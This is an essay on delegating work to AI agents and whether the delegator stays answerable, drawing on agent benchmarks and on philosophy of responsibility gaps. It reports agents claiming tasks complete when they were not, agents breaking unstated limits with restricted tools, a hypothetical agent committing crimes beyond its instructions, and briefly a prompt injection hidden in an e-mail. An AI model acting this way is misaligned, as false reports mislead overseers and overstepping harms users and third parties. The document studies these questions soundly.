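# Delegating to AI: what users need to know, and whether they can stay accountable for what the system does

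## What a person hands over when delegating to an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as a mail account, a file store or a payment service, whereas a chatbot only answers. The delegator is the person who gives the agent a task and the authority to act on it. Some authors call this person the "principal", a term from the economics of delegation. Delegators usually state the task in a sentence or two, and the agent decides the remaining details as it works.

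Delegation of this kind raises two questions. The practical question is what a delegator must be able to do, before the agent starts and after it finishes, to hand over a task responsibly. The moral and legal question is what the delegator must answer for when the agent carries out the task in a way the delegator did not foresee. Both depend on how much the delegator gives away, which is more than the wording of the task suggests.

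### From an instruction to a finished task

An AI agent consists of a language model, which interprets information and proposes actions, and a surrounding program called the harness, which assembles that information and manages the use of tools (Huang, Li and colleagues, *AM-Bench*, 2026). If a user asks an agent to arrange a meeting with another research group next week, the harness sends the model the request, standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model produces a plan and a first tool call, perhaps a calendar search. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model then proposes another call, such as sending an e-mail that offers two dates, and the loop repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of a call.

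*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a philosophical account of how people can oversee agents, divides delegation into specification, action and inspection. The delegator is present for the first and last stages. The agent's closing message is a weak basis for inspection because it is model output, not a log of events. In tests of deployed agents that Baum and colleagues cite, Shapira and colleagues recorded agents reporting a task as complete when the state of the system showed it was not.

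An instruction always leaves choices open. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework of agent capabilities, uses the example *book a flight*. The phrase omits the route, time, airline and ticket class, so an agent that starts work without asking has to choose all four. Huang and colleagues sort such omissions into goals (what result the user wants), context (which files, people or sources the task concerns) and constraints (what the agent may not do). Users may lack the time or knowledge to spell out all of these, and they are especially likely to omit constraints. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) treats it as common for users to state only the goal of a task and leave out safety and security limits.

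Longer instructions help only up to a point. A researcher may let her agent decline unsolicited media requests, then want an exception when the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues argue that no fuller wording of the original permission could have prevented every such case, since a fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation can count against it in another. Human assistants face the same difficulty, but they learn much of what their employer cares about through training and shared work, and the employer can ask them whether they see why something matters. Baum and colleagues hold that an AI agent has no professional socialisation of this kind, and that talking with it is not guaranteed to correct its dispositions. This may overstate the contrast, because a language model does acquire many habits and conventions in training, although they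 may differ from the delegator's.

Huang and colleagues tested how AI agents perform when instructions are unclear or incomplete. They wrote a complete specification for each of 48 computer tasks, then six poorer versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted all seven versions three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers scored completion (whether the agent did the job) separately from compliance (whether it stayed within the limits in the complete specification).

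| What the instruction lacked | Completion | Compliance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The 4.7 per cent in the bottom row is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because nobody had told the agents about the limits they broke and the test environments contained restricted tools for them to misuse. The row does show that a missing limit is harder to notice than a missing goal. A missing goal usually leaves the job unfinished, which is hard to overlook, but an agent can finish the job while breaking a limit it was never told about.

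The agents could have asked for clarification, but across the six poorer versions they did so in only 26.6 per cent of runs in one harness and roughly 9 to 11 per cent in the other three. Huang and colleagues estimated that even if every question the agents asked had been fully answered, compliance where the constraints were missing would have risen only to 9.4 per cent, because the agents so seldom asked about those constraints.

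In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked at where an agent finds the content missing from a request. They studied deep research agents, which plan a series of searches, collect documents and write a long report with citations. First they collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent, and picked out 203 cases in which the researcher rewrote a request after seeing the answer. In 176 of them, the final request contained information that the first one lacked, such as a period, a place or the proper technical term. The sample is tiny, and the selection favours this result because a satisfied user has no reason to rewrite a request. The sample was useful for showing which details real people leave out.

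Wen and colleagues then removed details of the same kinds from existing test questions and gave both versions to three agents. Answers to the less detailed questions generally met the original need less well. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited documents supported the text about as often as they did with the full questions. The agents' search queries contained fewer words from the user's question and more words with no visible source. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents were drawing on what the models had learned in training. Most often the agents went ahead with no sign of having detected the missing details. When they did detect them, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

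Someone who delegates to an AI agent hands over the work and every decision the instructions leave open. The agent makes those decisions using defaults that come largely from its training and the software that runs it. The result can look complete and well sourced but answer a somewhat different request from the one the person made.

### An agent that answers the mail

Baum and colleagues build their argument around a hypothetical case that fits most disputes about delegation. The head of a research group puts an AI agent in charge of her professional correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts and sends routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on items that need her attention. Her correspondents include collaborators, students, journalists and administrative staff, and her mailbox contains some confidential material. The agent handles dozens of items an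 hour.

The agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. A correspondent had asked for it, it was relevant to the exchange, and the recipient was in principle a peer. The agent had equally good reasons for several other forwards, but together they circulated confidential work more widely than the group leader would ever have accepted. The agent has also been declining meetings, each time because the slot was taken, the person was unfamiliar, or the topic seemed peripheral. Those refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice, when the group leader already has commitments to journalists and collaborators, and after some weeks one student has in effect lost her supervision.

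A well-informed reader could have stopped at least one e-mail in the manuscript case. In the student's case, no single message looked alarming because the harm lay in the pattern of refusals, and somebody who approved each refusal separately might have approved them all.

The group leader also could not check everything. At thirty items an hour, an eight-hour day brings 240 items, and checking each for one minute would take four hours, about as much time as she hoped to save. Baum and colleagues argue more generally that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of delegating, while an occasional look at overall figures is too coarse to reveal what she cares about. She may never have written down that students come first, or even noticed that she held this priority until the agent's record went against it.

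### The parties

The group leader is the delegator. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to use in its own work or service. If the university supplies the mail agent to its staff, the university is the deployer; if the group leader subscribes to it herself for her work, she may be both delegator and deployer. The provider is the company that builds and supplies the model or the agent. Baum and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act similarly distinguishes those who develop a system and put it on the market or into service from those who use it.

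"The provider" can also mean more than one company, since one firm's model can run in another firm's harness. The pairing affects the results the delegator gets. When Huang and colleagues moved one model from a harness called OpenClaw to another called NullClaw, its average success rate on the incomplete instructions rose by 8.6 percentage points. The same move lowered another model's rate by 8.1 points.

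Delegation also affects third parties, here the student without supervision and the collaborator whose confidential work went astray. They did not choose the agent or write its instructions, and they may not know that one was involved.

### Senses of responsibility

Calling the group leader "responsible" for the student's situation can mean at least five things, and she may be responsible in one sense but not another.

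A person is causally responsible for an outcome if she contributed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that she is to blame if she had no reason to expect it. The group leader is causally responsible for the lost supervision because the agent would not have declined anything if she had not put it in charge of her mail.

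A forward-looking duty is an obligation to see to something before any harm occurs. Such duties often come with a role. A driver, for example, has a duty to guard against collisions. As a supervisor, the group leader has to make sure that her students can reach her, no matter who or what manages her calendar.

Answerability means being open to a justified demand to explain what happened and give reasons for it. The student may ask why her requests were repeatedly refused, and the group leader owes her a reply. The leader might offer a justification, which denies that anything was wrong, by saying that the other commitments were more urgent. Or she might offer an excuse, conceding that the instructions should have treated supervision separately but denying that it would be fair to blame her. Accountability adds to answerability an institutional arrangement in which an identified party must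 answer to others and may face consequences, as when the university requires the group leader to account for the student's complaint.

A person is blameworthy when it is fitting to blame them, and this normally requires that they were at fault. The group leader would be blameworthy if she had noticed that the student had disappeared from her calendar and let the agent carry on.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty, and it may or may not depend on fault. If the stray manuscript caused a co-author financial loss, a court might have to decide whether the group leader, the university or the provider should pay, and its decision need not match anyone's moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) summarises the work of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who warned that finding a liable party can excuse everyone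 else, whereas accountability applies to all who had a part in the outcome.

### The conditions for blame

Philosophers usually recognise two conditions that a person must meet to deserve praise or blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition requires that she had enough freedom and influence over what she did. The epistemic condition requires that she was sufficiently aware of what she was doing, its possible consequences and what made it wrong.

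The group leader gave up control over each message, but she had control earlier, when she chose which folders the agent could open, whether it could send attachments and whether to use it at all. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven discuss a drunk driver who causes an accident. He may be unable to control the car, but the accident traces back to his earlier decision to drink. The comparison fits the group leader only partly, because everyone knows that drinking impairs driving, while few people have a clear idea of how a mail agent affects a supervisor's work. Much of the argument therefore depends on the epistemic condition.

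In the standard example, John presses a button on the wall of a gym. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. But it doesn't seem to excuse him if the ignorance is his own fault, for instance because he threw away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button.

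Several disagreements about John bear on delegation. Some philosophers blame him only if he foresaw harm of exactly the kind that occurred, while others require only that he believed somebody might get hurt. On the stricter view, the group leader is not to blame for the manuscript leak unless she foresaw a leak of that kind. On the looser view, it may be enough that she knew an agent with access to her files could do some damage with them. Many authors require neither, and ask instead whether she could reasonably have been expected to foresee the harm.

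Another dispute is whether people are to blame when they fail to think of something they know. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, although the allergy was not on her mind. Similarly, the group leader knew that the manuscript was confidential but did not think of this when she wrote the instructions. Philosophers who require conscious awareness at the moment of action would excuse her, unless the ignorance itself was culpable.

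Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is culpable. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that a person is to blame for her ignorance only if she earlier failed to inform herself and knew that this was wrong. If they are right, a delegator who never opens the agent's sent folder is blameworthy only if she realised that she ought to open it, and much careless delegation is blameless. Their opponents reply that she can be blameworthy if she was capable of becoming aware. That reply fits ordinary judgements of negligence better, but it leaves open how much a delegator is capable of noticing.

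Some philosophers conclude from cases like this one that a harm can occur for which no one meets the conditions for responsibility. They call this a responsibility gap. Whether the group leader's case is an example depends partly on her abilities. What she could reasonably have foreseen depends on what she understands about agents, what the software lets her see, and whether she can state her purposes and limits before the agent acts. Baum and colleagues call such a statement a normative agenda. It is fair to say she should have provided one only if people in her position can.

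## The view that no one may be rightly to blame

The group leader did not want her manuscript to leak, did not tell the agent to send it to that correspondent, and could not have predicted that it would. The same is true of the company that built the agent. According to a well-known argument in the philosophy of technology, there may be nobody to blame in cases like this. Andreas Matthias made this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004) about machines that learn while they operate, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) about weapons that choose their own targets.

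### The argument in steps

Put together, the two versions run as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harmful act only if she had control over it and could foresee it.
2. The user of an autonomous machine could neither control nor foresee the particular act that did the harm.
3. The maker could not do so either.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be to blame.
5. There are no other candidates.
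6. Therefore no one is to blame.

Matthias defends the first step from how people treat ordinary devices. A maker uses the operating manual to tell the user what the device will do, and with that knowledge the user takes over control. For simple things the manual is unwritten. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. Where neither party had control, neither is responsible. Matthias's example is a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

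He then changes the example so that the vehicle steers itself and learns from video images which kinds of ground are hard to cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator can point out that she gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the machine gathered the decisive data after landing. Similarly, the maker of a learning lift may be able to prove that overall waiting times will approach a minimum, yet have no way to predict that the lift will strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its maker cannot remove them all without stopping the learning.

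Supervision often cannot restore the missing control. Matthias discusses a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images and is meant for places where no senior pathologist is available. If an expert were there to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the system. The group leader who cannot check every message faces a milder form of the same problem.

Sparrow spends most of his argument on the fourth step. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. There was no targeting error, and the machine had reasons of a sort, such as that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyers that the system might attack the wrong targets, or if it had learned so much since it left them that its choices no longer reflected their work. The commander's orders influenced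 the machine but did not determine what it did. The only remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that people could hold it responsible only if they could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that would make them feel they had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. No existing or planned weapon is close to being able to suffer in this way.

Sparrow compares such machines with child soldiers. A child can make enough of his own decisions that the adult who sent him does not control him, but he does not understand enough to bear full responsibility. Sparrow thinks autonomous machines will be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

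Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that deploying autonomous weapons would be unethical. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must therefore change its moral practice and its laws. Sparrow's conclusion depends on a principle about killing in war, and no principle that strict applies to correspondence. Applied to a mail agent, the argument shows at most that no one is to blame for some harms, not that using the agent is wrong.

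### The wish to punish someone

John Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people seek to punish whoever is behind a moral harm, and that robots will cause more of these harms as they do more work. People will then want to blame the robots, or their makers and programmers. But the robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and the makers often neither intended the harm nor acted recklessly. Danaher calls this mismatch, in which people want to punish but nobody deserves it, a retribution gap.

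To support the claim about human psychology, he cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms, even when doing so leaves them worse off. He also cites the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people punish according to what an offender deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence.

Danaher separates this gap from the question of compensation, which he considers easier to solve. A legislature can make a company pay without proof of fault, or set up an insurance fund for victims, but neither measure makes anyone deserve punishment. He thinks people deserve punishment only if they acted with intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. He also expects any blame that reaches a maker to be weak, because large teams build these systems and no individual controls the result. He worries most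 about scapegoating, since people who cannot find anyone who deserves punishment may settle for someone who does not.

Danaher mentions manufacturers and programmers in his argument, but not users. If scapegoating is a real danger, a user who delegates is probably at risk before they are, because she is in some ways more exposed. The agent's messages go out in the group leader's name, and her correspondents know her, but few of them could name anyone who worked on the agent.

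*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), a reply to Danaher, challenges the intuitions behind the wish to punish. It classes them as deontological, meaning that they concern duty and desert rather than good consequences, and tries to debunk them by explaining where they come from. If the reply succeeds, a society has less reason to look for a culprit whenever a robot does harm. But the reply does not show that anyone was to blame, so it does not refute the earlier argument.

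### Four gaps, and the ones that affect a delegator

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes gaps in culpability, or blame, from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

The culpability gap is the one Matthias and Sparrow describe. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate it with an automated car that involves a driver, a carmaker, software firms, data from other drivers, and several public agencies. Any of the people involved might contribute to an avoidable crash and still have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could reasonably have predicted it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say bureaucracies and corporations produced this problem long before learning machines did. They worry that people who can count on an excuse have less incentive to be careful, and that victims are less likely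 to be compensated. Whether the group leader falls into this gap depends on what she had to foresee.

A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their reasons to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention a doctor who relied on a system she cannot explain, and so cannot tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis. Likewise, the group leader can tell the student why she uses an agent and what she told it to do, but perhaps not why it refused a particular request.

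The public accountability gap concerns officials who owe the public an explanation and cannot give one, for example because a private firm's system shaped the decision. It affects a delegator only when she acts for a public body, so it would apply to a civil servant who let an agent sort permit applications but not to someone who used an agent to book a holiday.

Active responsibility is a forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. A gap in active responsibility arises when people who design or use AI are not aware enough of this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explicitly include users. A group leader who never considers what automatic refusals might do to her students is a clear example of this gap. The gap exists before any harm occurs, and it can weaken the excuse that would otherwise protect her from blame. The argument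 that no one may rightly be to blame requires innocent ignorance, and hers is not innocent if she could and should have thought about her students.

### Foreseeing an act and foreseeing a kind of harm

The argument's second and third steps concern the particular act that did the harm, as Matthias intends. He says that a person is responsible only if she knows "the particular facts surrounding" her action, and he rejects statistical knowledge as a substitute. In his view, knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within one per cent of their best performance does not help to settle who is responsible when one goes wrong. A maker who hid the dangers of a lift could still be responsible for selling it, but Matthias treats that as separate from responsibility for what the lift did.

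Many ordinary judgements of blame require less. Someone who drives with worn brakes cannot know which pedestrian he will hit, but he knows, or should know, that worn brakes cause collisions, and most people would consider that enough to blame him. Sparrow accepts this point for artillery, where an officer who orders long-range fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target and remains responsible for the people they kill.

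The verdict on the group leader depends on which reading one uses and, on the looser reading, also on how broadly one describes the harm.

| What she must be able to foresee | The leaked manuscript | The student without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| The particular act | No blame: she could not foresee that message to that person | No blame: she could not foresee any one refusal |
| A specific kind of harm | Blame if she took too few precautions: an agent with access to confidential files may send one to an outsider | Probably no blame at first: few people would expect refusals to fall mostly on students |
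| Harm in general | Blame if she was careless: any agent will mishandle some messages | Blame if she was careless, for the same reason |

The first reading excuses too much. It would clear the driver with worn brakes. It would also clear nearly everyone who delegates, because people delegate to avoid deciding each act themselves. Baum and colleagues likewise argue that, for agents, a theory requiring control over individual messages produces a gap "by construction". Requiring only that she foresee harm in general excuses too little, because everybody knows that something may go wrong with any tool or assistant. That knowledge alone cannot separate careless people from careful ones.

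The most plausible of the three readings concerns foresight of a specific kind of harm. On this reading, foresight is necessary for blame but not sufficient, because the group leader must also have taken an unreasonable risk. Suppose she had blocked the agent from the manuscript folder and tested it on old correspondence, and the agent then found a copy of the manuscript attached to a forgotten email. She foresaw leaks and took sensible steps to prevent them, so it would be harsh to blame her. If the provider had been equally careful, nobody would be to blame for the harm. The argument is therefore sound on this reading for some cases, though far fewer than Matthias suggests.

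Whether anyone is to blame can also change over time. In the first week, the group leader may have had no reason to expect a pattern of refusals. After two months, she can see that the student no longer appears on her calendar, and each further refusal becomes harder to excuse.

Defenders of the gap can answer that foreseeing a kind of harm may make her to blame only for giving the agent too much access, which is a small fault, while the leak may be a serious harm. Danaher similarly argues that any blame assigned to a robot's makers will be too slight to match the gravity of what the robot did. The answer has some force, but it applies to carelessness of every kind. Two drivers may be equally inattentive when only one of them hits a child, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that driver is more to blame, a question they call the problem of moral luck. If the gap amounts to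 that problem, it did not originate with autonomous machines.

Sparrow agrees that unpredictability alone leaves the commander responsible. He argues instead from control, saying that once a machine really chooses its own targets, the choice is no longer the commander's. The group leader's agent does select recipients and wording that she never considered, but it is much less clear that it has ends of its own, which is what Sparrow means by full autonomy. He says the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. His argument covers a mail agent only if someone can show that its selections differ in kind from the scatter of artillery shells.

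### Replies from the sceptics

Several philosophers deny that there is a real responsibility gap. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the assumption that commanders lack control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. He argues that being in command can itself make a superior responsible, even when a subordinate or a machine makes the immediate decision. On this view, the group leader's responsibility for what the mail agent does would depend on what she could permit, forbid or stop, not on whether she wrote each message. A gap theorist can reply that command lets her decide whether the agent runs at all, but gives her only loose control over how it works. That reply is weakest where the software lets her set limits that the agent cannot override, such as a ban on sending attachments.

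Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) that harms caused by machines leave no gap in blame. Either nobody deserves blame for the harm, so none is missing, or someone involved earlier, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator, deserves indirect blame. They think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine's level of risk is higher than is morally acceptable. Baum and colleagues adopt this diagnosis for AI agents.

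Danaher concedes part of the dilemma. If nobody deserves punishment, he writes, then nobody who deserves it is escaping, and a strict believer in retribution has nothing to complain about. But he maintains that people's frustrated wish to punish is still a social problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would probably resist the comparison with blameless accidents, because the automated car crash in their example was avoidable. The people involved may each have acted wrongly, and the system's complexity gives each of them an excuse. The example suggests that people may be called "blameless" either because everybody took proper care or because nobody can show whose lack of care mattered.

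Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the problem seems severe because authors treat responsibility as a single thing. He favours a pluralist view, on which people can hold one another responsible in several ways. Where blame is out of place, it may still be right to demand an explanation or to expect someone to act differently. This view fits the student's case, since she may care more about getting her supervision back than about seeing her supervisor blamed. The gap theorist can reply that Tigard has not addressed the original claim, because it can be true that no one is blameworthy even if the group leader owes the student an explanation.

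Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks gap theorists to say more precisely when a gap occurs and why it matters. On why it matters, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to weaker incentives to take care, and Danaher points to scapegoating. Both are predictions about behaviour, which a philosophical argument alone cannot confirm. Saying when a gap occurs is harder for them, because the answer depends on what they mean by foresight. If they say blame requires foreseeing the particular act, gaps are everywhere, including in cases where people blame each other with good reason. If they say it requires less, they have to examine what each user and maker could have expected.

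In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens respond to Sparrow by proposing that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous device does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. An employer could ask something similar of staff who use agents. Such an agreement would settle who has to answer for a harm and perhaps who has to pay for it. It could not make the volunteer blameworthy if she did nothing wrong to bring the harm about, because people cannot transfer fault by consent.

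Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take a position between the camps. They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" who focus too narrowly on culpability. They also criticise "deflationists", a label they apply to the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, for underestimating how much AI changes attributions of blame and for neglecting the other three gaps.

### From makers of learning machines to users of agents

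Most of this literature concerns people who build machines or command them in war. Matthias also includes operators, and one of his cases resembles delegating to AI at home. He imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping, then runs into a child and injures him. He asks whether the parents are responsible because they switched it on, and leaves the question open.

Some of his reasons apply poorly to AI agents built on language models. His strongest examples are machines that keep learning by trial and error while in use. The language model in a mail agent usually stays fixed while it works, so its mistakes are not a by-product of learning on the job. He also assumes that society cannot do without these machines. But the group leader could have answered her own mail, or used the agent only for drafts, so she cannot claim that she had no alternative. She also had a form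 of influence the parents lacked, because she told the agent in ordinary language what to do and could have told it what to avoid.

Other reasons Matthias gives apply well to AI agents. He expected a machine's users and surroundings to shape its behaviour more and more, and its maker less. The mail agent's next step depends on the text that arrives in the inbox, which neither the provider nor the group leader writes. His account of the operating manual may apply even better to agents than to lifts. A manual transfers control from maker to user because it lists what the device will do, and no provider can list what a general-purpose agent will do with every message. On Matthias's theory, then, the user never fully takes over control from the maker.

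Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explicitly extends the gap to people who instruct AI agents. In one of his scenarios, a user sets a lawful goal, but the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime, possibly by hiring people through an online labour platform. Krook argues that the user cannot be responsible because she cannot predict how the agent will act, even though she prompted it. The agent may depart from her wishes because training gave it the wrong aims, because it makes an error, or because an outsider plants text that it treats as an instruction (a prompt injection).

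The argument has two weaknesses. First, Krook relies on the fact that users and developers lack "complete control" over an agent, but blame has never required complete control, as the example of the driver with worn brakes shows. Second, a prompt injection normally has an author. If an attacker hid a command in an e-mail to obtain the manuscript, the attacker is obviously to blame, even if nobody can find him, so the fifth step of the gap argument fails in that case. Krook's own proposals for reform also lend some support to the looser reading of foresight, because he would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and such risks are kinds of harm, not particular acts.

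Baum and colleagues take a different view of these delegators. They do not blame a delegator who gives reasonable instructions and checks the results conscientiously if harm still follows, but they argue that she remains answerable for it even though she is not at fault. If she was negligent in setting up or inspecting the agent's work, they apply ordinary standards of fault.

Those standards change with public knowledge. An early user could plausibly say that she did not know an agent might ignore an unstated limit. Huang and colleagues have since measured how often agents do this in tests, and a provider that explains such findings to users in plain language weakens this excuse. A provider that buries them in technical documentation leaves the user with more of an excuse and is itself harder to excuse.

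## The view that the delegator stays answerable

A delegator can be free of blame and still owe other people an answer. Baum and colleagues hold that the group leader must answer whenever her mail agent does harm of a kind that her role obliges her to prevent, even if she did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability, a concept from Maximilian Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), which builds on an idea of the legal philosopher Antony Duff. The word "strict" comes from criminal law, where an offence is strict if a person can commit it without intention, recklessness or negligence. Kiener also co-wrote Baum's paper on AI agents, so its support for his concept is not independent.

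### From a duty to an answer

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used it to illustrate agent-regret, a sorrow that includes wishing one's own actions had played no part. Kiener thinks the child's parents may demand that the driver acknowledge his part, explain what happened from his side, describe the precautions he took and assure them that he respects their rights. They may demand this even if they already know he drove carefully, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

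Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that type. Neither condition requires fault. Everyone who drives has a duty to guard against collisions, so the driver meets both conditions even though he did everything that duty required.

The supporting argument comes from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today but could not still has reason to take them tomorrow or make it up to them in some other way. Kiener extends this to the driver, who took the right precautions but did not prevent the death. The next best thing he can do is answer to the parents. If he shrugged the death off as bad luck and walked away, he would disrespect them and so harm them again. Kiener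 offers this as the best explanation of what the driver ought to do, but acknowledges that the argument is not conclusive.

Ordinary compassion gives any bystander a reason to comfort the parents, but it does not explain why they can require the driver, and nobody else at the scene, to account for his driving. Other philosophers also separate responsibility from fault. Tannenbaum, in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, argues that a person can be morally responsible for a harm even if her action was neither wrong nor blameworthy. *No Such Thing as Accident* defends a stronger claim, that nobody can find a person causally responsible without finding her morally responsible too. This claim is so broad that it might make the correspondent who asked for the group leader's manuscript morally responsible for the leak, since the leak would not have happened without the request. On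 Kiener's account, the correspondent has nothing to answer for unless he had a duty to guard against leaks.

Baum and colleagues apply the account to AI agents in these steps:

1. A role brings duties to guard against certain types of harm. A supervisor must see that her students can reach her, and a member of a research institution must protect confidential work.
2. The limits and priorities that a delegator sets for an agent (her normative agenda) put those duties into words.
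3. Setting the limits, checking the agent's record against them and revising them is how a delegator guards against the harms.
4. A delegator who does this conscientiously is therefore carrying out her duty.
5. If a harm of the relevant type occurs anyway, she must answer for it, whether or not she was at fault.

The last step relies on Duff's principle that what people must answer for after a harm depends on what they had a duty to see to before it. The group leader must therefore answer for whether the limits she set were adequate to her role, and whether she checked and revised them as carefully as the risks required. This doesn't depend on whether she foresaw or controlled the message that leaked the manuscript. Baum and colleagues add that perfunctory oversight does not fulfil this duty. If no one can properly oversee an agent, the delegator's duty is to put off using it.

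Step 3 is too strong, because Baum and colleagues hold that a delegator doesn't need to do anything further in her role to meet the duty. The group leader could also keep a fixed hour each week for students, or store manuscripts on a computer the agent cannot reach, and these precautions may work better than any instruction. This only slightly weakens the conclusion, however, since answerability follows from having the duty, not from how she carries it out.

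The delegator's role matters more. A supervisor's duties to her students are well established, but the role of someone who asks an agent to sell her old bicycle is less clear. Kiener says that everyone who develops or uses AI shares a general duty to guard against the risks normally associated with the activity. Users of self-driving vehicles, for instance, must keep to the prescribed limits and stay alert. Drivers learn what that involves from a highway code and a driving test. People who delegate their shopping or correspondence have neither, and until customs are established, reasonable people will disagree about what a private delegator had a duty to prevent.

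### What counts as an answer

Answerability always connects two parties. Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, describes being responsible as being held responsible for something, by some person or body, within a social practice. Baum and colleagues make the same point in the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms. The student who lost her supervision holds a power, because her asking for an explanation obliges the group leader to reply. Only people whose interests the limits were meant to protect hold this power, so a stranger who reads about the case cannot oblige the group leader to reply.

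If a co-author complains about the leaked manuscript, the group leader can reply in several ways. She might justify the leak by saying that the group had agreed to share drafts freely with peers and that the benefits outweighed the risk. She might offer an excuse, for instance that a software update gave the agent access to more folders and nobody told her. She might claim an exemption if the harm falls outside her duty, as when the co-author complains that the recipient neglected his own deadlines to read the paper. Or she might deny the causal claim, for instance because somebody else had already posted the manuscript online. If none of these replies is available, she can acknowledge what happened or apologise.

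Baum and colleagues put apology at the end of this list, as the reply left when the others fail. Kiener's example of the lorry driver suggests that apology has a larger role. The driver drove well and has a complete defence, but offering the parents only that defence would be inadequate. Kiener thinks that where everybody knows the driver took care, a short statement such as "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control" may be enough.

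Answering for a decision therefore differs from giving a technical report on it. An eyewitness can describe the collision, but the driver has to say what he was trying to do and why it seemed right. Likewise, the group leader still owes the student an answer even if she cannot reconstruct how the agent weighed a particular request, and she can still explain her own choices. This meets only part of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's worry about opaque systems, because there may be nobody who knows why the agent turned the student down.

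Strict answerability is also milder than strict liability in law. Under strict liability, proof that a person took every precaution makes no difference to the verdict. A person who is strictly answerable can use the same proof to show that she deserves no blame, but she must produce it when someone entitled to an answer asks for it.

### Shoemaker's objection

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable. He distinguishes three conceptions of responsibility, namely attributability, answerability and accountability. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the separation and defends a unified account. But both tie answerability to a person's judgement. For Shoemaker, a harm reflects someone's judgement if she still endorses her reason for acting as she did, or if it makes sense for her to review and change how she decides.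 The driver had no reason to hit a child, and he has no bad habit to correct. A group leader whose limits and checks were beyond criticism is in the same position.

Shoemaker supports this by arguing that a person is answerable for an action only if she had access to the reasons against it. Access requires the ability to respond to those reasons and an opportunity to do so in the situation. If she could not have foreseen the harm, she had no such opportunity.

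According to Baum and colleagues, Kiener replies that answerability does require an opportunity, but that there are two kinds. A driver may have one at the moment of action, when he sees a child step off the kerb, and may also have had an earlier one to take precautions, such as having his brakes serviced. People who take a precaution are already responding to the reasons against the harm, because those reasons are why they take it. Anyone with a duty to guard against a type of harm has had this earlier opportunity.

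This defeats the objection as Shoemaker states it. When the group leader sets up the agent, she can bar it from the manuscript folder, and she would do so because the manuscript is confidential, which is also the reason not to leak it. She has had access to that reason and acted on it, even if she was in a meeting when the e-mail went out.

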